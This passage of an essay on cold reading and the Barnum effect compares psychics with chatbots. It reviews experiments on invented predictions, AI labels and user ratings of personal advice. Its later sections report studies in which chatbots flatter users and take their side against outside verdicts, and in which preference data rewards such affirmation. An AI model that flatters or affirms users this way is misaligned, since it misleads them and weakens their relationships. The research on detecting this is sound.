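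Sitters can interpret a medium's statements very loosely. In the transcript that Schwartz and colleagues printed, one sitter agreed that her father was speaking of the loss of a child, then that it had happened twice, and then that it had happened three times. Some statements also fit far more people than one would expect. Wiseman and O'Keeffe cite a survey of more than 6,000 people in which over a third said they had a scar on their left knee and over a quarter had someone called Jack in the family. If the two are unrelated, a medium who mentions both has at least an even chance of being right about one or both.

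They recommend blind judging, a swap test in which sitters rate their own readings and other people's without knowing which is which. Sitters will still stretch vague statements and remember selectively, but they should do so equally for every reading, so these habits cancel out when researchers compare the scores. If a sitter accepts 83 percent of her own reading and 80 percent of a stranger's, for example, only the three-point difference could reflect something specific to her. Blinding also removes the label effect, since no reading is labeled as hers. Researchers also have to keep the medium and the sitter apart, because blinding doesn't stop the medium from picking up clues from the sitter's voice or appearance.

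O'Keeffe and Wiseman (2005), in *Testing alleged mediumship*, used both safeguards. Five professional mediums each gave an hour-long reading for each of five sitters, for a total of 25. Mediums and sitters stayed in separate rooms and never met, and the sitters did not hear the readings. The researchers transcribed the readings and split them into 1,169 items, all of which each sitter rated. Every sitter had one reading a day for five days, so a mention of the weekday could not reveal whose reading it was.

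Jarrett (2005), in *Testing mediums*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, reports that, with one exception, the intended sitter tended to rate the statements lower than the other sitters did. The statements that everyone rated highly were usually general ones, such as "Yes, a relative. Is it a man?"

Other researchers have objected that the mediums had not first shown that they could work under such conditions, that they had to fit five one-hour readings into five and a half hours, and that some of the items combined several statements. The mediumship researcher Julie Beischel collects these objections in Psi Encyclopedia's *Modern Mental Mediumship Research (Overview)*. She believes that other blinded experiments have shown some mediums to be accurate. In one that she published with Schwartz in 2007, sitters chose between their own reading and a decoy, and picked their own for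 81 percent of the 16 readings. Later experiments have had conflicting results, as have two meta-analyses published in 2021.

Sixteen readings are weak evidence of messages from the dead. But whatever explains the 81 percent result, it is useful evidence that sitters in a blind test can pick out their own reading when something in it distinguishes it from the decoy.

People may not recognise a personality sketch of themselves even when experts wrote it. Hyman describes a 1955 experiment in which Sundberg gave 44 students a personality test and had two experienced psychologists write a sketch of each student from the results. Each student then chose between this sketch and a fake one that would suit anybody. Twenty-six of them, or 59 percent, chose the fake. Hyman concluded that general statements are more persuasive than the best individual ones, but a split of 26 to 18 could easily be chance.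 The safer conclusion is that the students couldn't tell which sketch was about them.

None of these experiments measures how much cold reading inflates ratings. O'Keeffe and Wiseman's sitters read transcripts and never spoke to the mediums, so the mediums could not use most of the techniques Hyman describes. Subtracting these sitters' ratings from the 77 and 83 percent in the earlier experiment would not measure the inflation either, because the mediums, sitters and procedure were all different. Measuring it would require people to rate the same reading both openly and blind. O'Keeffe and Wiseman suggest using their method to check similar but non-paranormal claims in clinical, occupational and forensic work.

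### Are chatbots accidental cold readers?

In 1977, Hyman called Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot Doctor "a primitive cold reader". Doctor, a version of ELIZA, imitated a psychotherapist by turning the patient's statements into questions. When it couldn't do this, it printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on". According to Hyman, people became emotionally involved with it even after learning that it was a simple program, and many refused to believe that no human was typing the replies.

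Disclaimers may not help much with human performers either. 18Forty's *AI Knows You Better Than You Think. That's a Problem* describes work by the psychologist Gustav Kuhn in which many participants believed a mind-reading act was genuinely psychic, even though they had been told the performer was a magician.

In 2023 the writer Baldur Bjarnason argued that modern chatbots reproduce the psychic's technique by accident. Enthusiasts are the most likely to use chatbots heavily, just as believers are the most likely to visit a psychic. Users are warned that the technology is young, which excuses its errors, much as psychics excuse theirs by saying the spirits are hard to hear. The user types a message and gets a reply that sounds specific but, in Bjarnason's view, is only a statistically likely continuation. Users who want to believe find ways to connect the reply to themselves, and they become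 more convinced the longer they talk.

Bjarnason doubts that anyone planned this, and blames the way companies train chatbots on human rankings. The workers who rank the answers have little time or expertise to check facts, so they judge by tone and sentence structure, and the model learns to produce statements that sound right. This is a plausible explanation for a confident tone, but a less convincing one for Barnum statements, since they don't describe the workers who rank them. Bjarnason offers no ratings or experiments to support the account.

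The clearest match is a craze from the autumn of 2024, when people asked ChatGPT to use all their past interactions to tell them one thing they might not know about themselves. Simon Willison tried this prompt. ChatGPT had only a few notes about him, including that he programmed in Python on a Mac, spoke in public and had built several open-source tools. It praised his "consistent focus on blending efficiency with creativity" and added that he might not fully recognise this balance in himself. The reply named two of his projects, so it wasn't entirely generic, but the praise would suit most people who build software. A user can't easily reject a trait they supposedly haven't noticed, although here the prompt had asked for one.

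The prompt also made the answers seem more credible by implying that ChatGPT had been studying the user across all their conversations. At the time, Willison explains, it could draw only on the current conversation, the stored notes and any instructions the user had saved. Some people on Twitter disliked hearing that their insights might be junk. Willison conceded that someone with a longer and more personal set of notes might get a better-grounded answer, and that even a horoscope can prompt useful reflection.

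Ordinary advice resembles cold reading in some ways. An opening such as "It makes sense that you feel torn" fits almost anyone who asks about quitting. Chatbots also restate what users have told them, and a user may credit the chatbot with the insight, as the tea-leaf client did. Within one conversation, users can scroll up to see who mentioned something first. Checking is harder when a chatbot brings up a detail that the user mentioned months earlier and has forgotten.

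Users also do much of the interpreting. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) analysed online posts about chatbot fortune-telling and found that 34.45 percent expressed surprise at a prediction that matched reality. Many users took the coincidence as validation. People whose predictions failed may have been less likely to post about them, so the figure doesn't measure how often users are impressed.

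Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, interviewed 22 regular users of AI fortune-telling in China and studied 1,842 community posts. Users often repeated a question with slight changes until the answer matched their expectations. A human psychic has to steer away from misses, but these users discarded the misses themselves. If each answer had a 30 percent chance of feeling right, the chance that at least one of four would feel right is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent, even though the answers had not improved. A user who rated only the last answer would leave the earlier misses out of the rating. However, Ling and colleagues found that people facing major life decisions were more careful and often treated the predictions as only one input among others.

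Cold reading is a poor comparison when a chatbot uses real details to change its advice. If a user mentions that a job offer lapses on Friday, a good answer will take that deadline into account. In a test of mediums, a fact like this would count as a leak, but an adviser is supposed to use it. Models can also infer things that users don't state. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) tested whether chatbots could infer users' main personality traits from conversation, including in a condition where the chatbot had only the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant. A chatbot's remark about a user's character can therefore fit that user to some extent, although inferring a trait correctly is not the same as giving good advice.

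*You can validly be seen and validated by a chatbot* (Sotala, 2024) gives an example that a stock spiel could hardly produce. Sotala had shown Anthropic's chatbot Claude a list contrasting useful reactions with emotionally charged ones, such as fixing a mistake versus feeling worthless because of it. Claude connected the list to "emotional fusion", a term from Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for getting caught up in one's emotional reactions. Sotala hadn't mentioned the therapy or been thinking in its terms, but had analysed the underlying concept before. This is only one anecdote, and Sotala judged the fit. Still, the remark was specific enough to be wrong and would have made little sense as a reply to most other messages.

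Chatbots also give information that users can check elsewhere, such as how much notice an employment contract requires. Whether it is correct doesn't depend on how the user feels about it.

Bjarnason also concludes that language models do not reason, and that their intelligence is an illusion in the user's mind. The comparison with psychics gives a good reason to distrust the testimony of impressed users, but it doesn't establish this conclusion, because a model could impress people for bad reasons and still be able to reason. Researchers needed blind tests to find out whether mediums had any ability, and they need performance tests to find out what a model can do. Such tests have contradicted Bjarnason. In 2024, AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system built around a language model, solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and the proof-checking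 program Lean verified its solutions. Lean checks each step by fixed rules, whereas a psychic's client fills gaps in a reading with their own memories. Newer models have progressed to open research questions. A chatbot with such abilities could still tell a worried employee that part of them values stability, and the employee's thumbs-up would not show how much thought had gone into the advice.

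## Experiments with invented predictions and false labels

People who are satisfied with a fortune-teller or chatbot might be responding to a real ability. Experimenters can rule this out by inventing the output without using any information about the person it supposedly describes. They can also keep a text the same and change only what they tell people about it. Without such controls, researchers can cite the Barnum effect as an explanation but can't easily test it. *Divination by Prompt* (2026), which examines chatbot fortune-telling on Chinese social media, attributes the apparent accuracy of the predictions largely to the Barnum effect and confirmation bias. That may be right, but social media posts can't establish it because they over-represent predictions that seemed accurate.

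### Invented predictions about investors

Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, tested whether people who believe horoscopes also tend to believe AI predictions about themselves. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of the 238 who finished and passed the attention checks. Participants entered the date, hour and place of their birth, took a short personality test adapted from the Myers-Briggs, and played an investment game. They spread $10,000 of pretend money over investments of high, medium and low risk for ten rounds, each standing for a year. Lee and colleagues had promised them personalised predictions about their future investing from astrology, personality psychology and AI. In fact the researchers had prepared every prediction beforehand. (Even the "customized" portfolio that players saw during the game was the same for everybody.)

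Half the participants read that they invested rationally, understood their emotions well and could expect above-average returns. The other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average. Each person read three versions of the prediction in random order, each attributed to a different source. The versions made the same claims and differed mainly in how they began. The astrological version opened with the Moon drawing close to Saturn, and the AI version opened with a map made from "your clicks, likes, and digital whispers".

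Participants then rated their agreement with eight statements about each prediction, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Two statements concerned the prediction's validity, two its personalisation, two the reliability of its source and two its usefulness. One of the personalisation statements, "The prediction describes me very well", is close to a pure measure of how well participants felt the prediction fit them.

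Lee and colleagues report a baseline validity rating of 5.10 for the AI prediction. This is a statistical model's estimate for one reference group, women with a bachelor's degree who read the favourable version, so it is higher than the average for all participants. Lee's thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, gives plain averages across the three sources of 4.89 for the favourable version and 3.70 for the unfavourable one. The two groups were the same size, so the overall average was about 4.3, just above the midpoint of the scale. That is close to the average in Ballová Mikušková and Čavojová's first experiment.

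Participants rated the astrological version 0.66 points lower for validity than the AI version, and rated the personality version about the same as the AI version. In older experiments, people accepted a description equally whether it was attributed to astrology or psychology. The astrological version may have scored lower here because the text predicted investment returns, or because participants read all three versions in succession and so noticed the source. Every version named a source, so we can't tell whether the AI label raised belief or the astrology label lowered it.

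Whether the prediction was pleasant made more difference than its source. Validity ratings were 1.19 points lower for the unfavourable version, and the drop was similar for all three sources. A second analysis of the same 238 people, in Lee's thesis, compares all four kinds of rating:

| What people rated | Favourable version | Unfavourable version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | 5.18 | 3.70 | 1.48 |
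| Validity | 4.89 | 3.70 | 1.19 |
| Reliability of the source | 4.07 | 3.32 | 0.75 |
| Usefulness | 4.34 | 3.61 | 0.73 |

Lee also estimated these ratings with a model that allows for participants' traits. In this model, people rated favourable predictions 42 percent more personalised than unfavourable ones (5.50 against 3.88), 36 percent more valid, 27 percent more reliable and 22 percent more useful. These percentages depend on the scale starting at 1. If it had started at 0, the same answers would have turned the 42 percent into 56 percent. The differences in points are a safer guide, and by that measure favourable predictions raised ratings of personalisation about twice as much as ratings of usefulness. People who felt well described were still fairly lukewarm about the source. Feeling well described doesn't fully carry over to other ratings, which counts somewhat against the rating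 link.

Flattery may not be the only reason for the gap. Participants had just spent ten rounds investing, so the cautious ones had reason to reject the word "impulsive". Ratings of the unfavourable version also varied more, as would be expected if some participants recognised themselves in it and others didn't. For personalisation, the standard deviation was 1.90, compared with 1.32 for the favourable version. Lee and colleagues did not compare the ratings with how each participant had played.

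Invented predictions can be true by chance, although the thesis calls these "demonstrably false". Some participants presumably were rational investors and were right to say so. The text is also bolder than a typical Barnum statement, since it can't be true that nearly everyone will earn above-average returns.

The more serious limitation is that no group received accurate predictions. If a forecast based on each person's own play would have scored 5.2 for personalisation, the invented favourable forecast did as well as a real one would have, much as Poškus's general profile did as well as an accurate one. If the real forecast would have scored 6.5, people were much better at recognising themselves than the experiment suggests. The experiment shows that people will accept invented predictions, and accept pleasant ones more readily, but it can't measure how much they overrated those predictions.

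Analytic thinking gave no detectable protection. Lee and colleagues measured it by combining trick questions, including one about overtaking the runner in second place, with a questionnaire on how much people enjoy thinking. Validity ratings were 0.13 points higher for each extra point on the combined score, the opposite of a protective effect, but this association was not statistically significant. Ballová Mikušková and Čavojová had found only weak protection, so the two results are not far apart.

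Paranormal beliefs were a better predictor. A person who scored 20 points higher on the scale for these beliefs, which ran from 15 to 95, rated the AI prediction about 0.4 points more valid. People who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI one. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign of "rational superstition", an irrational trust in technology that passes for a scientific attitude. But the three versions made the same claims about the reader, so a person who really does invest calmly, or who agrees with most things in surveys, would agree with all of them whatever the source.

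### Overselling and underselling a chatbot

Expectations can affect performance as well as ratings. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people word puzzles and led some of them to believe, falsely, that an adaptive AI was helping. These people expected to do better, and they still believed afterwards that they had done so. Participants with higher expectations also tended to solve more puzzles. Warnings may not undo such effects. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), participants still worked faster and better with a fake AI after researchers told them to expect poor performance from it. If belief in a chatbot makes people act on its advice with more energy, they are right to give it some of the extra credit.

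In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) attached false descriptions to working chatbots. Each of their 162 participants used one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Participants first saw a page that listed a name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity for the model. The page was accurate for a third of them, oversold the model for another third, for instance by presenting GPT-3.5 as GPT-5, and undersold it for the rest. Everyone then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

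Before these tasks, the oversold group rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and the undersold group at 4.79. Afterwards, the oversold group rated it lower than before and the undersold group higher, but the gap had not fully closed. The remaining gap is striking because the oversold participants mostly had worse models. Nobody can undersell the weakest model in a family or oversell the strongest, so two-thirds of the oversold group were using the weakest and two-thirds of the undersold group the strongest.

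Morabito and colleagues had GPT-5 score each finished piece against a rubric. Stronger models led to significantly better work (a standardised coefficient of 0.44), while the description of the model made no significant difference (0.14). GPT-5's marks correlated with those of human raters at only about 0.30, which was also how well the human raters agreed with each other. Because the scores were noisy, the experiment may have missed a small effect of the description.

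The quality of participants' work did not predict how their opinions of the model changed during the tasks. Opinions rose most among people who said the model had met or exceeded their expectations, which is unsurprising because the two questions overlap. They also rose among people who became more confident in their ability to do the tasks. Morabito and colleagues didn't test flattery, but affirmation could plausibly produce the same confidence. A user who is told that it took courage to ask may feel more capable and then think better of the chatbot, even if its advice is no better.

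These results apply only partly to advice. Morabito and colleagues point out that in their tasks the model produced much of the work regardless of how much people trusted it. With advice, trust determines whether people follow it, so a false description can change the outcome as well as the rating. The acronym task showed a hint of this, as the oversold group's submissions were about twice as close to the model's wording as the undersold group's.

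### A false "written for you"

Morabito's landing pages described how capable the model was, not how well its answers suited the user. A direct test of whether a label changes how well advice seems to fit would give everyone the same chatbot reply, telling half that the chatbot had written it for them and the other half that it was a standard answer. Nobody seems to have published such a test for chatbot advice.

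*Cognitive Biases and Perceptual Distortions in Human-Computer Interaction* (Suwanaposee, 2024) reports the nearest experiment, in which people saw identical film recommendations and were told either that these were personalised or that they were not. The supposedly personalised recommendations got lower quality ratings on average, though the difference was not significant. Snyder's horoscopes, by contrast, got higher ratings when the label was more personal.

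One explanation is that a horoscope, unlike a list of films, describes the reader. People may defer to a test about how self-critical they are, but they have a fair idea of whether they want to watch a western. A personal label could even lower ratings, because people expect more from a list made "for you". If this is right, the label would raise ratings of "Part of you values stability" more than ratings of "look at your finances", and a chatbot reply contains both kinds of statement. This explanation is a guess, and one null result with films is weak evidence of how people respond to advice about their jobs.

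Other experiments have separated actual personalisation, which is what the sender did, from perceived personalisation, which is what the recipient believes. Across three experiments, recipients could mistake a personalised message for a generic one and a generic message for a personalised one. Messages worked better when recipients perceived them as personal, whether or not the sender had personalised them. This is weaker evidence for the rating link than it appears, because recipients form this perception themselves, and someone who already likes a message may be readier to believe that it was meant for them. Snyder and Suwanaposee avoided this problem by assigning people a false label.

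Actual personalisation may not raise ratings by itself. In *Tailored to you*, participants with a personalised chatbot rated its competence and the appropriateness of its responses no higher than the control group did.

Another way to separate the text from the label is to withhold the label. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), people read charity appeals that matched their own profile, matched a false profile or were generic, without being told which was which. For example, a young, religious, right-leaning man might read an appeal written for a secular, left-leaning woman. Participants then divided a real bonus of ten cents between themselves and the charities, so the researchers could measure donations as well as ratings. An experiment on chatbot advice could combine this design with Suwanaposee's to vary the text and the label independently.

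### When the AI label lowers ratings

Chatbot users generally know that a machine wrote the answer, and this can lower their ratings of it. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies to their own emotional situations. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. Those who suspected that the supposed human writer had used AI gave lower ratings.

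Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated one of these studies with a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and analysed the answers of 272 participants. Participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds while a person or an AI supposedly wrote a reply, and then rated the reply's empathy. The average rating was 9.15 out of 10 with the human label and 8.46 with the AI label, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original study. Ratings were still very high among participants who correctly believed that an AI had written the reply.

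*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, reports that people rate AI's wording as more empathic than human wording, but rate a text as less empathic when they think AI wrote it. In an experiment summarised in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, these effects roughly cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by the AI and the human when both responses were accurately labelled.

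These findings seem to conflict with the evidence on authority. In the older experiments, people accepted a personality description from a computer about as readily as one from a psychologist, and Lee's participants found AI as believable as personality psychology and more believable than astrology. The different comparisons explain part of the conflict, because it is easier for AI to be rated above astrology than above a sympathetic person.

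Lee's participants also answered a different question from Rubin's. They judged whether a prediction was accurate, which depends on what the source could know, while Rubin's participants judged whether a reply was empathic, which depends partly on whether the source could care. People may readily believe that a computer has worked out how they invest and still doubt that it feels for them. Rubin and colleagues' results support this distinction, since the label mattered most for replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. In Zhao's replication, the label significantly lowered ratings of these aspects of empathy, but the drop for understanding was smaller and not significant. The feeling that advice fits is closer to feeling understood than to feeling cared for, so the AI label may reduce it only a little.

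Experiments with other kinds of text mostly fit this pattern. According to Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, people engaged less with identical posts when they carried an AI label, and the effect was strongest for emotional posts. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments in which 27,491 people rated the same poems and stories lower when they thought a machine had written them. Policy arguments seem less affected. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports on an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages were equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by AI or by a human expert, although most participants believed the labels.

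Lin and Zhang had GPT-4 rewrite health rumours and their corrections from an official Chinese debunking site as social media posts, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*. The Debrief's *AI-generated content* reports that the 433 participants rated accurate posts as less credible when the posts carried an AI label, but rated false ones as more credible. The distinction between competence and care doesn't explain why one label would have opposite effects on true and false claims about food safety. The effect of an AI label varies a good deal from study to study, and this distinction accounts for only some of that variation.

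The AI label matters less for ratings of chatbot advice than these experiments suggest. Every answer a chatbot gives carries the label, so it may lower all the ratings somewhat, but it can't explain why a user prefers one answer to another. It also doesn't remove the Barnum effect, since someone can rate a reply lower because a machine wrote it and still rate it higher because it seems to describe them. The label does affect where people go for support. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* points out that most earlier researchers assigned people to a human or an AI instead of letting them choose. Outside the laboratory, people who dislike the idea of a machine's sympathy can avoid chatbots, so the users who rate the answers are probably less put off by the label than Rubin's participants were.

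## Trials that compare ratings of advice with its results

A thumbs-up at the end of a conversation about quitting a job can reflect how the answer reads, but not how the advice turns out. Researchers need a standard independent of the user's rating to judge the outcome.

Some researchers have measured people's well-being weeks after they received advice. Others have looked at how people treat those around them, such as whether they are willing to apologise after a quarrel, or have asked independent judges to assess the advice. Each measure has faults. Well-being depends on much besides one conversation, so good advice may have no visible effect on it. An apology may benefit the person who receives it more than the user. Judges also disagree. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had licensed clinicians, career coaches and relationship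 counsellors grade how harmful AI advice was. The experts' agreement was only slight to fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.11 to 0.35, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

Expert judgement can still show that users' approval is misplaced. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people preferred AI advice that experts considered worse. It also cites an analysis of real conversations which found that users sometimes rated exchanges higher when the model made decisions for them, for example by scripting a sensitive personal message word for word.

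In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng and colleagues call a request oracle-like if it asks the model for a judgement or decision on a personal matter, and not just for information that would help the user decide. Their first example is "Should I take a career risk by quitting my job?" People once took such questions to oracles and astrologers and now take them to chatbots. The researchers analysed 68,000 prompts from two public collections and 140,000 that 52 volunteers donated from their chat histories. Oracle-like requests made up a growing share of the volunteers' personal questions. The volunteers underestimated how often they made them, and many were surprised and dissatisfied when they saw their figures.

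A sample of 52 volunteers can't show how common it is for users to ask chatbots for personal advice, but surveys and usage data give a rough idea. Luettgau and colleagues cite estimates that up to 20 percent of users do so regularly. More than a billion people use chatbots each month, so that could be as many as 200 million people.

### A trial that followed people for weeks

In July 2025 Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Each person chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it, such as "Do you think that you have chosen the wrong career path?" Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem in that area with GPT-4o.

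The researchers randomly assigned these people to eight versions of the chatbot. The versions differed in whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific, actionable advice, and whether they included the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers. A ninth group, the control, discussed a hobby or interest instead. About 95 percent of participants returned two to three weeks later.

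Among people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also gave the hobby group plenty of advice, and 59.5 percent of that group said they had followed it. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. These are self-reports, and some people may have been reluctant to tell the researchers that they had ignored the advice.

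Immediately after the conversation, participants had rated how concrete, safe and surprising the advice was, whether they intended to follow it, and how valuable it was to them and would be to other people. The gap between the two ratings of value would show how far people thought the advice suited them in particular. Luettgau and colleagues used the ratings to predict who would follow the advice. People who intended to follow it were much more likely to do so, and people who found it surprising were somewhat more likely. Neither rating of value improved the prediction. Value may still matter, because people who find advice valuable usually intend to follow it, and the analysis already included intention. The result for surprise is mildly encouraging, since Barnum statements rarely surprise people.

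People often followed the advice, but the results for well-being were much less impressive. The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into one score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up the difference was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Depression and anxiety worsened for similar proportions of people in every group.

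The follow-up survey also included the question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" The personal-advice and hobby groups gave similar answers. In both, people who had followed the advice gave scores about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not. The advice may have helped everyone who followed it, whatever its subject. But people who act on advice may also like to think that it worked, or people who were already improving may have had more energy to act. A rating given a few weeks later therefore doesn't necessarily measure results.

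The trial had no group that went without a chatbot. It shows that discussing a personal problem did no more for well-being than discussing a hobby, but not that the advice was useless. The well-being score was very stable, with correlations of at least 0.89 between measurements. Someone who finally booked a medical appointment because of the chatbot may have received excellent advice and still been no happier three weeks later.

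Giving the chatbot personal information raised the proportion of people who followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. Well-being at the follow-up was only 0.05 higher than without the information, and still no higher than in the hobby group. Every version of the chatbot received the person's topic and their answer to a question about it, so this comparison measures only the benefit of further details. Those details may have improved the advice or made people feel better understood, and the trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

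In an exploratory analysis, people whose chatbot flattered them more were more likely to follow its advice. But users influence how a chatbot talks to them, and someone eager for encouragement might both prompt more flattery and be more willing to act on advice. Researchers have to vary the flattery themselves to determine its effect.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Yu and colleagues first used their ELEPHANT test in *Social Sycophancy* (2025) to compare how much chatbots and human advisers affirm people. They later published the test at a machine-learning conference as *ELEPHANT* (2026). It draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. An answer can protect face by approving of the user or by avoiding anything that would correct or impose on them. In the 2025 version, eight models answered 3,027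 open-ended personal questions that people had also answered. GPT-4o labelled both sets of answers, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators.

| What the answer did | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Reassured the user emotionally | 76% | 22% |
| Used hedged, indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggested only coping or reflection | 53% | 17% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 90% | 60% |

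The human answers came from Reddit users and professional advice columnists. Both groups write for strangers, so they may be blunter than a friend would be. Cheng and colleagues do not treat the human answers as correct, and the differences alone don't show that the models gave worse advice.

The test has something closer to a standard of quality when it uses posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch. The top human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate. On average, the models cleared the poster in 42 percent of the cases where the readers had not.

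Another test presents the same conflict once from each side, so it doesn't need the readers' verdict. A model fails if it tells both narrators that they are in the right. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student project from January 2026, Wang applied this test to the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and found less of this behaviour. Answers may also depend on how people reach a model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the answers that models give in their chat apps with those they give through the interface for programmers. The percentages above are therefore a poor guide to any particular chatbot in use today.

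In ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues compared the preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three public preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional reassurance and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing. This is a correlation, and the preferred answers may have been better in other ways.

### Affirming answers to real and imagined conflicts

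Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test the effects of such affirmation. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four posts from r/AmITheAsshole. Readers had judged all four posters to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o's answers had supported them. Half the participants read an answer that supported the poster, and the other half read one in a similar style that argued against the poster.

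In the third experiment in a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

Participants rated the affirming answers higher in all three experiments, by 0.64, 0.90 and 0.46 points on a seven-point quality scale. They also trusted the affirming source more and were more willing to use it again. They became more convinced that they had been in the right, by 2.04, 1.53 and 1.04 points, and were less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of participants who had received a disapproving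 answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received an affirming one.

For the imagined conflicts, this is good evidence that ratings of advice can differ from its quality. Participants gave higher ratings to the answers that contradicted the readers' verdict, which serves as an outside standard. Many also praised the chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and this was about as common with the affirming chatbot as with the disapproving one, so participants don't seem to have knowingly rewarded the affirming chatbot for kindness.

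The participants' own conflicts are harder to interpret because nobody had judged who was at fault. The researchers asked for ambiguous disputes, such as leaving someone out or getting involved in someone else's business. Some participants were presumably in the right, and the disapproving chatbot would have advised them badly. Becoming less willing to apologise for something that wasn't their fault would not necessarily have left them worse off. However, the affirming answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which suggests a real difference in quality regardless of who was to blame.

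The experiments also had no neutral answer for comparison. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took supposedly neutral answers as approval. Without a neutral group, we can't tell how much of the gap in ratings came from people rewarding affirmation and how much from them marking down a chatbot that had just called their behaviour unjustified.

In the second experiment, participants rated the same text 0.64 points higher for quality when they believed that a human, rather than AI, had written it. But an affirming answer made them feel in the right and less willing to apologise to a similar extent whether it was labelled as AI or human.

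### Three weeks with an affirming chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, addressed the lack of a neutral comparison. They did not instruct their neutral chatbot to take a side, and they ran each answer through the model again to remove any remaining approval. In the longest of their five studies, they randomly assigned 1,364 people to an affirming chatbot, this neutral one, one that challenged the user's views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical approval could do harm.

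People with the affirming chatbot felt more understood than people with the neutral one. They also found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. Feeling understood was the only one of these measures that rose over the three weeks, and it rose with the neutral chatbot as well. Yet the chatbots kept no record of earlier conversations, so they knew no more about the user on the last day than on the first. Felt fit grew without any growth in the information that real fit depends on. (Users may have learned to explain themselves better, which would have improved the answers somewhat.)

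People with the affirming chatbot rated their conversations as more helpful than the neutral group did, but they felt no better understood by other people, showed no more intellectual humility and were no happier overall. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with others as before. In a content analysis, the affirming chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others.

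The effects on social life were small and concerned how people felt about their relationships, not how the relationships fared. In an additional study of 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with the affirming chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked with the neutral one. This result is hard to reconcile with the large effects Cheng and colleagues found, unless their disapproving answers produced much of those effects. This explanation is tentative because the two teams asked different questions.

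Two of the other studies measured more precisely what people credited the affirming chatbot with. In one, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the affirming or the neutral chatbot. They rated the affirming one higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations), for recognising their strengths (0.73) and for giving them certainty (0.39). The difference for practical advice and new perspectives was only 0.07 and not significant.

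In the other trial, 500 people tried the affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which, and then chose one to continue with. The affirming chatbot received 54.6 percent of the choices, well above the third expected by chance. The people who chose it were more likely than the others to explain that their chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

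These users could evidently tell comfort from advice when the researchers asked about each separately, much as Lee's participants had rated personalisation and usefulness differently. A thumbs-up button or a choice between two answers doesn't let users make this distinction. Ibrahim and colleagues knew that a choice meant "it understood me best", but a reward model would receive the same choice only as a win.

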